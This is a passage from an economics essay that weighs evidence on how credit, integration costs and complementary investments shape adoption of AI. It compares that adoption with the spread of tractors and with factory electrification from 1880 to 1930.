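This is a serious challenge to Clarke, because it shows that adoption can be slow without a shortage of credit. But it doesn't show that credit was plentiful. Manuelli and Seshadri assume a perfect rental market, and a farmer who can rent a tractor for a week doesn't need a loan to buy one. Such a market existed to some extent, since farmers with tractors ploughed for their neighbours for a fee. Wages also can't explain the 1930s, when they fell by half within four years but the number of tractors still rose. The likely causes in that decade are therefore better tractors, steadier crop prices and easier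 credit.

Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, tried to isolate the effect of credit using data from 3,018 counties. In simple comparisons that allowed for differences between states, counties that received more federal farm loans did not gain tractors any faster. But the government directed loans towards places in distress, where farmers were unlikely to buy machinery, so these comparisons would hide a benefit.

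To get around this, the economists looked for influences on a county's federal funding that had nothing to do with demand for tractors. They used a county's latitude and longitude within its state, among other things, on the theory that officials favoured areas settled more recently. With this method, they found a large effect: raising federal loans by $76 per person in the farm population, a typical difference between counties, increased the growth of tractors by about 0.7 of its typical variation.

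The size of that estimate is hard to trust. These geographical and political factors predicted the loans only weakly. When the economists controlled for farm size and tenancy, the prediction became weaker still and the estimated effect nearly doubled. Location could also affect tractor use in ways their controls missed. The draft supports the view that credit sped up adoption in the 1930s, but it doesn't establish by how much.

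Tractors may have spread much faster than historians had thought. *Reshaping the Landscape*, by Olmstead and Rhode, reaches this conclusion by treating the tractor as a replacement for capital that farmers already owned. A farmer with healthy young horses had good reason to keep using them, and many firms have the same reason to keep software that still works.

Evidence from other technologies also suggests that finance plays some role. Stokey (2018) shows that in Edwin Mansfield's study of twelve innovations, profitability, the initial outlay relative to firms' assets and the industry together explain almost all the variation in the speed of adoption. But the equation estimates six numbers from only twelve cases, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it appears. A large outlay also puts more of the firm at risk, which would slow a cautious firm even if it had good credit.

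*Financial Development and Technology Diffusion*, by Diego Comin and Ramana Nanda, compares the spread of 16 technologies in 55 countries between 1870 and 2000. Capital-intensive technologies spread faster where banks and financial markets were more developed, but only soon after their invention. Comin and Nanda suggest that local finance matters most while firms are still experimenting with how to use a technology commercially. If the same holds for AI, credit should matter more now than in ten years. But it is debatable whether AI counts as capital-intensive, because its builders need enormous amounts of capital while most of its adopters need much less.

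### How European firms pay for AI

The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from the European Central Bank's survey. Ferrando and colleagues estimated how much more likely firms were to use AI if they reported a given source of finance, compared with firms of similar size in the same country and industry. A subsidised loan here means a bank loan that a public body supports, for example with a guarantee or a reduced interest rate. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and a dash means the estimate wasn't statistically significant.

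| Source of finance | AI use, all firms | AI use, under 250 employees | AI use, 250 or more | Planned AI investment, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal funds | 8.7 | About 8 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Subsidised bank loans | 7.2 | About 8 | – | 7.2 |
| Ordinary bank loans | 5.4 | 4.6 | – | 4.3 |

Internal funds, which are mostly past profits, have the strongest overall link to AI use. Smaller firms' AI use is linked to internal funds, subsidised loans and ordinary bank loans, while large firms' AI use is linked only to internal funds. Large firms' plans for new AI investment are also linked to subsidised loans (8.7 points), but not to ordinary bank loans.

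Ferrando and colleagues conclude that a firm's ability to adopt AI seems to depend heavily on the strength of its balance sheet, and that weaker firms may be missing out on profitable projects. They add that the euro area relies more on banks than the United States does and has less venture capital, which suits investment in physical assets better than investment in skills and software. These claims are plausible, but the regressions can't establish them.

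Profitable firms have more internal funds, but they may also have better managers who would adopt AI in any case. The controls for size, country and industry don't remove that difference. Causation can also run the other way. A firm that has already decided to invest in AI may apply for a subsidised loan, and public lenders may prefer applicants with innovative projects. The analysis doesn't trace particular loans to particular AI projects, so a loan may have paid for something else, such as a lorry.

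The survey also defines AI use so broadly that it counts occasional use of a free chatbot, which needs no finance. If firms with internal funds are more likely to use even a free chatbot, the association between internal funds and AI use must partly reflect other differences between firms. The results for planned investment are more relevant because they concern spending, but they leave the same doubts about cause and effect.

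The results vary by industry. Internal funds add 20.4 points to AI use in accommodation and transport, only subsidised loans matter in information technology and research (12.6 points), and only ordinary bank loans matter in construction (10.4 points). An analysis with so many subgroups will produce some large differences by chance, even if one can think of an explanation for each.

Reliance on internal funds is also hard to interpret. A large company may pay for AI from profits because it has more cash than it needs, while a small one may do so because no bank will lend to it. Kaplan and Zingales found this problem in the accounts of American manufacturers. A stronger test would use a subsidy programme that scored its applicants and funded everyone above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off would be nearly identical except for the money, so a gap in their later use of AI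 would be good evidence that finance had caused it.

Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, report that among firms in the early stages of using AI, those with stock-market or venture-capital owners plan to put 17% of their investment into AI, compared with 8% for privately owned firms. They attribute this gap partly to better access to funding. But among the most advanced users, privately owned firms plan to put in 21% and the others 12%. Access to outside shareholders may help a firm start using AI, but it isn't necessary for heavy investment later.

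Money can't remove every obstacle. Among firms with venture-capital backing that used AI only moderately or not at all, 39% told Ferrando and colleagues that they lacked skills, and 31% said AI didn't fit their existing systems. Both shares were higher than for firms with any other type of owner. The survey included few such firms, but they should find it easiest to raise money for AI.

### Small American firms and their banks

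The Federal Reserve Banks surveyed small employers in autumn 2025 and found that about 46% used AI, 15% planned to start within a year and 33% had no plans to. Cost was a challenge for 21% of users and 32% of those planning to start. Among firms with no plans, only 13% gave cost as a reason, while 56% thought AI didn't apply to their business.

Combining these figures gives about 9% of all small employers that weren't using AI and named cost as a problem, and about 18% that had no plans to adopt it because they saw no use for it. Cheaper credit wouldn't help a firm that sees no use for AI, and it would help only some of those that named cost as a problem. A firm may call AI too expensive because it can't raise the money or because the benefits are too small, and the survey doesn't separate the two. The respondents weren't a random sample, although the Reserve Banks weighted the answers to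 match the country's small firms.

Many small firms have trouble raising money. Of those that applied for finance in the previous year, 42% received the full amount, 36% part of it and 22% nothing. The most common reason for applying was to cover operating expenses. A business that borrows to meet its payroll is unlikely to take on a project that won't save money until its second year.

Banks have started to consider AI when they decide whom to lend to. In the Federal Reserve's *January 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices*, 60 American banks compared their current willingness to lend with their willingness at the beginning of 2025. For firms benefiting from AI, the share of banks more likely to approve loans was 10 to 20 percentage points larger than the share less likely to. For firms harmed by AI, the share less likely to approve loans was larger by at least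 50 points. Banks reported no change for firms with little exposure to AI.

Many more banks have therefore become less willing to lend to firms that AI hurts than have become more willing to lend to firms that it helps. This could make it harder for struggling firms to catch up. A translation agency that is losing customers to AI might survive by rebuilding its own work around AI, but its bank is now less likely to lend it the money. The survey counts banks, though, not the dollars they lend. Its question was also about the type of firm rather than the purpose of the loan, so it doesn't show whether a bank would be willing to lend for AI integration.

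Lending standards for businesses then stayed basically unchanged in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices*. But the Federal Reserve described finance as "generally accommodative" for large businesses and "somewhat restrictive" for small ones (quoted in Coleman, 2026, *Main Street Monday*). Small businesses took out fewer loans and used credit cards more. American credit cards typically charge around 20% interest, the rate at which the project in the worked example loses money.

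### Does paying by use remove the constraint?

Cash and credit arguably matter less for adopting AI than they did for earlier technologies. A farmer in 1925 had to buy a whole tractor, and a factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy motors, which may be one reason incorporated factories electrified earlier. A firm in 2026 can rent AI by the month or by the amount of text it processes. The provider has already paid for the chips, so the adopter has nothing large to finance.

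The median Ramp customer spends so little on AI each month that hardly any business would need to borrow to spend the same. A shortage of credit therefore can't explain why a firm hasn't yet tried light use, such as a chatbot.

A firm that rents AI still has to pay to integrate it. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) examines what small American firms wrote about AI in a 2024 survey. Owners who wanted to use it mentioned the price of suitable tools and the time and capacity needed to train staff and upgrade their systems. In the Federal Reserve Banks' later survey, 37% of firms planning to adopt AI named the time for implementation and training as a challenge, and 32% named cost. Time is partly a financial problem, because the firm has to pay people while they learn.

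In the worked example, the whole $1 million is the cost of integration. The $300,000 annual saving is what remains after paying the AI supplier, so cheaper AI would raise it. The firm that pays 20% for its capital would need to save about $361,000 a year to break even. Cutting the supplier's bill by $50,000 a year wouldn't be enough for the firm to go ahead, but a 17% fall in the cost of integration would.

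Paying by use also brings a risk that owning equipment doesn't. The bill grows with the amount of work, and the firm must pay it in cash every month, much as the farmer with a tractor had to buy fuel. The firm can cancel its subscription more easily than the farmer could get out of his loan. But once it has reorganised around AI, it may no longer have the staff or procedures to do the work without it.

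In the European survey, significant use of AI is about equally common among firms of every size. This is unexpected if metered pricing has shifted the need for financing from trying AI to relying on it. Credit should then affect how heavily firms use AI more than whether they use it at all, and small firms, which find it harder to borrow, should lag in heavy use. They probably keep up because integration costs less in a small firm. A company with five employees can change how it handles invoices in an afternoon, without consultants or a loan, while one with 5,000 has to change many connected systems and retrain whole departments.

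## Integration costs and the other investments AI needs

The $1 million integration bill in the last section's worked example would cover several kinds of work. The model needs data it can read and software that links it to older systems. Specialists have to check that the setup is secure and legal. Managers have to redesign jobs and train people for them, and someone has to keep checking the model's output.

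Most of these complementary investments create intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software, skills and work processes.

### Fitting an inspection system into a factory

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 metal parts a day (an invented figure) and wants to use cameras and AI to find the faulty ones, a job people now do by eye. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems and the disruption they can cause.

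1. **Data.** Engineers need pictures of good and faulty parts, and experienced inspectors have to label them. If 1% of parts are faulty, collecting 2,000 examples of faults takes 20 days of production.
2. **Links to old systems.** The software has to tell a machine to remove each bad part and record the result in the factory's quality database, which may be much older than the cameras.
3. **Security review.** A system that can stop the production line gives an attacker a new way to do so. The IT department has to decide what the system may control and whether pictures of the products may leave the building.
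4. **Trial.** Managers don't yet know whether they can trust the system, so they keep the human inspectors working beside it and pay for both. They may also hold more half-finished parts in case the line stops.
5. **Checking.** If the system catches 95 of the 100 faulty parts and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, it rejects 293 parts a day, about two thirds of which are fine. Someone has to look at these again, and five faulty parts still get through.
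6. **Jobs and training.** The inspectors now examine 293 parts instead of 10,000, and they need to learn how to adjust the cameras. They may also have been the people who noticed when a cutting tool was wearing out, so the factory needs another way to get that information to the machine operators.
7. **The rest of the factory.** Faster inspection doesn't increase sales if the packing department can't keep up. The factory may have to automate packing too.

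A current model that already recognises many kinds of damage would probably need fewer labelled pictures, but this would mostly lower the cost of the first step. Most of these costs are the same whether the factory makes a thousand parts or a million, so they are easier to recover in a plant that makes a few products in large numbers than in a workshop where every order is different.

### The productivity J-curve

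In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how this sort of work can distort productivity statistics. Economists measure total factor productivity (TFP) by comparing output with the labour and capital used to produce it. When employees spend a year building an AI system, the statistics count their wages but mostly leave out the asset they create.

Suppose a firm that normally produces $10 million of goods a year moves a tenth of its staff and equipment to AI integration for one year, so its output falls to $9 million. The new system then adds $250,000 a year for five years, which just repays the $1 million of lost output at an interest rate of 8%. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and is then 2.5% above its old level for five years. True productivity never changes, because the firm also produces a $1 million asset in the first year that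 nobody counts, and that asset contributes to output over the next five. A chart of measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like the letter J.

For growth in the whole economy, the size of the error is

true TFP growth - measured TFP growth = (λ/z - 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I - g_K)

Here z is the price of one unit of visible investment, such as a server, and λ is what the unit is worth once installed and working, so λ/z - 1 is the hidden investment that goes with each visible dollar. This hidden investment includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding or changing capital quickly. The term zI/Y is visible investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock it has built up. If there are several types of capital, the total error is the sum of the errors for each.

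Suppose firms spend 1% of output on visible AI investment, and each dollar of it needs $3 of hidden investment. If investment grows by 50% in a year and the stock by 30%, the statistics understate growth by 3 × 0.01 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.6 percentage points. Measured growth of 1.0% would then mean true growth of 1.6%. Years later, visible investment might be 2% of output and growing by 4%, while the stock grows by 9%. The statistics would then overstate growth by 3 × 0.02 × (0.09 − 0.04), or 0.3 points. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still making large hidden investments.

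The amount of hidden investment is the hardest number to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden investment from share prices, on the theory that investors pay for a company's skills and processes as well as its buildings and computers. They cite earlier research in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.8 of market value, though with a standard error of about $4. The 2021 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* concludes that counting the intangibles connected with computers and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

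For AI, they asked how much hidden investment would explain the slowdown in American growth from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. The answer for 2017 was $107 billion, or 2.7 to 4.1 times measured corporate investment in AI. They thought this was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when firms spent much less on AI. A revised summary of the 2018 paper describes AI's effect on measured productivity as "small but growing".

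These estimates depend on investors valuing companies correctly. A company's shares may also be expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method could count the extra value from either as intangible capital. That makes the method risky to apply to AI companies during an investment boom.

The J-curve is also hard to test early. The theory assumes that hidden investments eventually repay their cost, but a firm that wastes $1 million on a failed AI project has the same first-year dip in measured productivity as one that spends it building something valuable. Disappointing productivity figures are therefore consistent with a later surge but aren't evidence for one.

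### Early losses in American factories

McElheran and colleagues looked for the J-curve in individual businesses. Working with the Census Bureau, they studied about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021. They also compared 2012 and 2017 data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms, assuming that hardly any used AI in 2012, and then tracked the firms' growth until 2021. They combined managers' answers about AI into an index and measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a typical difference between plants.

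In 2021, plants that used more AI had 1.3% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. Firms that adopted more AI between 2012 and 2017 became about 2% less productive relative to other firms. Well-run firms are probably more likely to adopt AI, which would make these comparisons understate the loss.

A third estimate, meant to remove that problem, is a 44% fall in TFP. It relies on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower output per worker than similar plants. If AI caused the whole gap, a full standard deviation more AI would cut output per worker by more than half, and TFP by 44% after accounting for differences in capital. McElheran and colleagues apply this estimate only to the roughly 3% of plants where expertise determined whether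 they used AI heavily.

The 44% figure is hard to believe even for those plants. The difference in AI use is so small that the calculation multiplies the productivity gap, and any error in it, by about twelve. One possible source of error is that managers who have never thought about AI have no reason to complain about a lack of AI expertise, and may also run less productive plants. As a check, McElheran and colleagues looked at workshops making varied products to order and at single-plant firms, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. They found no clear productivity gap there, as they had hoped, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a 6% gap. The losses of 1% to 2% are more credible as averages.

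The same method suggests that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. If so, the factories really were producing less from what they had during the dip, whereas in the original theory the dip is just an error in the statistics.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. These estimates cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues warn that they are probably somewhat too high. The gains are also small compared with the earlier loss of about 2%, although the productivity measures differ. The average firm seems to have started recovering by 2021, but there is little sign that it had caught up.

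In the 2012–2017 estimates, AI is associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity in older ones. Later growth follows a similar pattern. McElheran and colleagues report that AI added about 2% to young firms' productivity growth between 2017 and 2021, but that figure is for a brand-new firm, and the same equation gives about 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less than others, perhaps because they could spread the fixed costs of AI over growing sales.

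Older plants may lose more because AI disrupts management practices that used to work. In many factories, workers know the production targets, regularly review the results and report problems. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI sharply reduced these practices in plants at least 25 years old, and that this explains about half of those plants' productivity loss. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated a third. This explanation is plausible, since a factory that replaces its inspectors can lose what they knew. But the economists infer the loss of these practices by comparing plants in 2021, again using the doubtful measure of expertise, so the exact share is unreliable.

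All these data predate today's models. The survey covered technologies such as machine vision and AI-controlled robots, and only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. An office that gives its staff a chatbot doesn't have to rebuild a production line, so it has less to lose at first. The results are more relevant to firms that redesign their main operations around AI.

### Training and software in European firms

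Research on European firms finds productivity gains rather than losses. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank used surveys of more than 12,000 firms between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4% on average, without reducing employment. The effect was 7.9% in firms with at least 250 employees and 4% in those with 50 to 249, with no significant effect in smaller ones.

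More productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the economists used the AI adoption of similar American firms in place of each European firm's own. They matched each European firm with five American firms in the same industry that were of similar size and had similar records on investment per employee, innovation, performance monitoring and raising money from shares or bonds.

This solves only part of the problem. A European firm that innovates and monitors its performance will tend to match American firms that do the same, and those American firms use more AI. The European firm may be more productive because of its innovation and management, which the final comparison doesn't control for directly, so the 4% could include some of their effect.

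AI raised productivity more at firms that also spent on software, data and training. When a firm spent an extra 1% of its total assets on software and data in a year, AI's effect on its productivity rose by 2.4 percentage points. The same extra spending on training raised the effect by 5.9 points. For a firm with $50 million of assets, that would mean spending another $500,000 a year, so few firms could repeat the increase many times. At firms that spent nothing on training, AI's estimated effect was about 3.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

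This fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment, though firms that spend heavily on training may also have better managers. The result for spending on reorganisation and better business processes, which is central to the J-curve, fits less well. The estimate was positive but too imprecise to show a clear difference, and firms may find such spending hard to report because much of it is managers' time.

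The European gain and the American loss don't necessarily conflict. The European survey covers services as well as manufacturing and counts the analysis of large data sets as AI. It also mixes firms that have just adopted these tools with others that have used them for years and may be past the dip.

### What firms name as barriers

The European Central Bank's survey asked firms that used AI moderately, rarely or not at all what was holding them back. Ferrando and colleagues report the answers by size of firm:

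| Barrier | All firms under 250 employees | 50 to 249 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Data, privacy and ethical concerns | 16% | 19% | 23% |
| Incompatible software or hardware | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 20% | 12% | 8% |

Large firms can usually see a use for AI but have more trouble fitting it into their many connected systems. Regulators and the public also watch them more closely. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 23% see no use for AI. Skills are a problem for firms of every size.

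Only 9% of all these firms said that AI's costs exceeded its benefits. By contrast, 43% of the American plant managers in McElheran and colleagues' survey named cost as a barrier, 28% had no use for AI and 12% lacked expertise. The difference is probably due largely to the technology, because a chatbot costs far less than a camera system on a production line. A firm that names skills or incompatible systems is also describing a cost, since with enough money it could hire specialists or replace the software.

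Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI adoption across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They classed a lack of data, expertise, compatible technology or uses for AI as "mismatch" obstacles. Fewer firms adopted AI where these obstacles were common, and this link grew stronger over time, while the links with cost and with legal and privacy concerns weakened. Adoption was higher in industries that had invested more in training and organisation before 2021.

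The economists point out that cause and effect could run both ways. Firms often discover what they lack only when they try to use AI, so wider adoption could also produce more complaints about skills. Complaints would then be a poor guide to how much faster AI would spread if firms had the skills they need.

### Programmers write more code but release little more software

AI has sped up the first step of software development, but the delay has mostly moved to later steps. This happened even though software development should be one of the easiest places to benefit from AI, since the work is already digital and programmers adopted AI early.

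In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who began using AI with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the programmers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

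A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and test the result. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. The usual formula for production with this elasticity shows how severe the limit is. Suppose that the two kinds of effort matter equally at first:

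output = (½A^(-3) + ½H^(-3))^(-1/3)

A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent -3 comes from (0.25 - 1)/0.25. Doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The equal weights are an assumption, and different weights would change the 26% ceiling.

Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in app stores but no increase in total use, so some of the extra software may have had little value. However, Quartz (2026) points out that the study doesn't cover companies' internal software, which includes much of the code that connects AI to older systems. Agents that work on their own became widely available only in mid-2025, and some of the code written since then may not have been released yet.

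*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows 802 developers at a firm that ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer completed roughly doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Completed pull requests are better evidence of useful output than a count of saved changes, because a colleague normally reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the product.

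Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, even without counting one of the tools or the time people spent on engineering and review. After the order, reviewers wrote about 40% more comments on average. The company got more finished changes, but each one seems to have needed at least as much human attention as before.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people who work on software projects. Of these, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents also complained about low-effort submissions from newcomers. Volunteers on a public project have less control over strangers than a company has over its employees, whom it can discipline for careless work.

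### Can AI lower its own integration costs?

An optimist could reply that AI will increasingly do the integration itself. A coding agent can write the software that moves records out of an old billing system, test the connection, and write instructions for the staff. If agents get good enough at this, integration costs will fall, and slow adoption so far will be a poor guide to the next few years.

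In the last section's example, a firm that paid 20% for its capital would go ahead only if the $1 million cost of integration fell by at least 17%. Suppose that $400,000 of that cost is programming, and AI agents cut that part by 60%. The total falls by 24%, to $760,000, and the project becomes worth doing. But if the firm also has to spend $100,000 on checking the agents' work, the total falls by only 14%, to $860,000, and the project still isn't worth doing.

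Some evidence suggests that software has become easier to build. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that programmers began publishing new software packages at a faster rate around the time coding agents appeared. It also counts about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md, which describe how a project works for coding agents to read. These files are a small complementary investment, because someone writes down once what each new agent would otherwise have to work out. But the growth in packages doesn't prove that agents caused it, or that people have more software they can use.

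Agents also do better at some parts of integration than others. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which agents did best on fairly simple, low-risk tasks such as documentation. Work on an undocumented system that handles a bank's payments is complex and risky. However good the programming is, someone must still decide who may see customers' records, persuade departments to share their data and take the blame for mistakes.

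The barriers that firms name indicate roughly how much agents could help. Agents could help with incompatible systems and replace some of the specialists whom firms can't find. They would help less with privacy, and not at all if a firm really has no use for AI. Cette and colleagues found that missing skills and incompatible systems mattered more over time, which suggests that AI hadn't solved these problems by 2025. However, few firms in their data could have used a capable agent for long, so the finding is weak evidence about the agents available now.

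The case for self-integration will be stronger if agents also take over reviewing and testing. Demirer and colleagues estimated a low elasticity for an early period when people did most of that work, and it could rise as firms learn to trust automated checks. Firms would still have to decide how much checking is enough, which will differ between a holiday calendar and a payroll system.

AI can also spread through new firms, which have few existing systems to integrate it with. In the European survey, only 12% of firms less than five years old named incompatible systems as a barrier, compared with 25% of those aged five to ten. Firms founded since ChatGPT's release are much more likely to use AI intensively. Yet among young firms that use AI moderately or less, 23% see no use for it and 21% distrust its results, both higher shares than in any older group.

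## Factory electrification, 1880 to 1930

People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy often point to American factories, which needed about forty years to switch most of their machinery from steam to electricity. In the usual account, the factories gained little from the change until the very end. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in 1990, in an article on why computers had not yet raised productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article, applies his argument to generative AI.

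David dated the first central power stations, which sold electricity to many customers, to 1881, and Thomas Edison's station in Lower Manhattan opened the following year. Around 1900, 3% of American homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts the motors' share at 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

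Productivity took off even later. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly all factories at once. These included electricity and the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. Hourly wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices within about a decade, and employers became choosier about whom they hired.

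Electricity therefore explains only part of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that put its share between a quarter and a half. Even at the higher estimate, other factors contributed more than 2.5 percentage points a year, which alone is much faster than productivity grew before 1919.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

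In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory. Devine cites estimates that turning the shafts alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

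The first factories to electrify kept this system and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The owners could now use power from a dam upriver, but work inside the mill went on as before. The main point of the BBC's popular account, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, is that replacing the engine with a motor was not enough.

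In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for about 5,260 feet of shafting, or roughly 120 feet per motor. Managers could switch off one department while another worked late. They could also put departments where a long shaft would not easily reach. The Keating Wheel Company did this in 1897 in a factory with six separate wings.

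Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. If energy was 2 percent of costs, using a quarter less coal reduced total cost by half a percent, which was a weak justification for rebuilding a factory.

The larger gain came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could move heavy parts. Roofs no longer had to support the shafts, so new buildings could be lighter, and some had skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

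In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same machines and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they probably overstate an ordinary factory's gain. But even a third of the reported gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

Unit drive was also expensive. A motor driving a group of machines had to meet only their average demand plus a margin, since they rarely all ran at full power together, while a motor driving a single machine had to meet that machine's peak demand. Unit drive therefore often required a total motor capacity five to seven times greater. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive, and a textbook from 1928 still described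 built-in motors as a trend. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, but Devine infers from such evidence that unit drive became the most common only in the 1920s.

### Why owners kept their steam engines

David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to factories that still worked. An example with invented numbers shows why an owner might sensibly keep one. Suppose an old steam factory spends $90 a unit on labour, materials and fuel. A new electric factory would spend $75, plus $20 a unit to repay the cost of building it. The steam factory's owner can't recover the money already spent on the building and engine, so keeping the factory costs $90 a unit and replacing it costs $95. A newcomer has to build a factory either way. If a new steam factory would cost $18 a unit to build, its total would be $108 a unit, so the newcomer would choose electricity at $95.

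The established owner in this example understands electricity and can borrow easily. If cheaper finance or lighter buildings cut the construction cost from $20 to $14 a unit, the owner will replace the factory immediately. David and Wright similarly argue that good conditions for investment in the 1920s gave firms the chance to build fully electric plants.

This explanation fits some decades better than others. Multiplying Devine's percentages by his figures for total capacity gives the amount of each kind of power in American factories, in millions of horsepower:

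| Year | Electric motors | Steam, water and other direct drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 0.5 | Over 9.3 |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Between 1899 and 1909, factories added about as much direct drive as electric drive. Owners were still buying new engines, so attachment to old ones can't explain this. In the next decade, direct drive stayed level and all the net growth was electric, as one would expect if new factories chose electricity and old ones kept what they had. Factories did not start getting rid of steam engines much faster than they bought them until the 1920s. The motor figures for 1929 exaggerate the change somewhat, because unit drive needs much more capacity to do the same work.

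Something other than old equipment therefore held electricity back before about 1910, possibly the supply of power. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it, and their prices had fallen substantially since about 1914. Many small firms could not afford their own power plant, so they had no real chance to electrify until a utility arrived.

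Some utilities also helped customers with the upfront cost. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free. The Southern Power Company invested in southern cotton mills to win them as customers. These offers suggest that a lack of money and a lack of technical knowledge were both obstacles to electrification, although a company may subsidise its customers simply to beat its rivals.

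### Evidence from North Carolina

Most studies of electrification rely on totals for whole industries, because the federal census records for individual factories in this period no longer exist. Damron instead used reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926. They cover 714 cotton mills, which he could follow over time, and thousands of factories in other industries.

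The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. On a logistic curve, that gives a k of about 0.22, or 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. Devine's national figures after 1909 give a k of only 0.12, or 37 years, but they count horsepower, which is closer to depth of use. The mill figures count any use, so a mill that ran one motor beside its steam engine counts fully. The US Census Bureau's survey of AI also counts any use, and it implies a k of about 0.5 if every firm eventually adopts AI. By that measure, AI has been spreading a little more than twice as fast as electricity did in these mills. The ratio is about four only when the survey is compared with Devine's horsepower figures.

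Damron compared the change in each mill's output after it electrified with the change over the same period at mills that had not electrified. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by 9%, although the range of uncertainty for the second figure is about 1% to 17%. The mills that electrified first had not been more productive beforehand, so good management is a less likely explanation for the gain. But if a mill replaced its spinning machines or its manager at the same time, the estimated effect of electrification would include any improvement from that change too.

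Electrified mills had about 7% more spindles per worker, too small an increase to explain much of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably more valuable cloth. Damron concludes that they must have arranged their machines better, though he has no floor plans to confirm it. He also finds that all-electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills without electricity, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more. This fits the idea that a factory had to abandon the old system to benefit. However, this compares different mills, and the all-electric ones were more likely to be new, with modern machinery of every kind.

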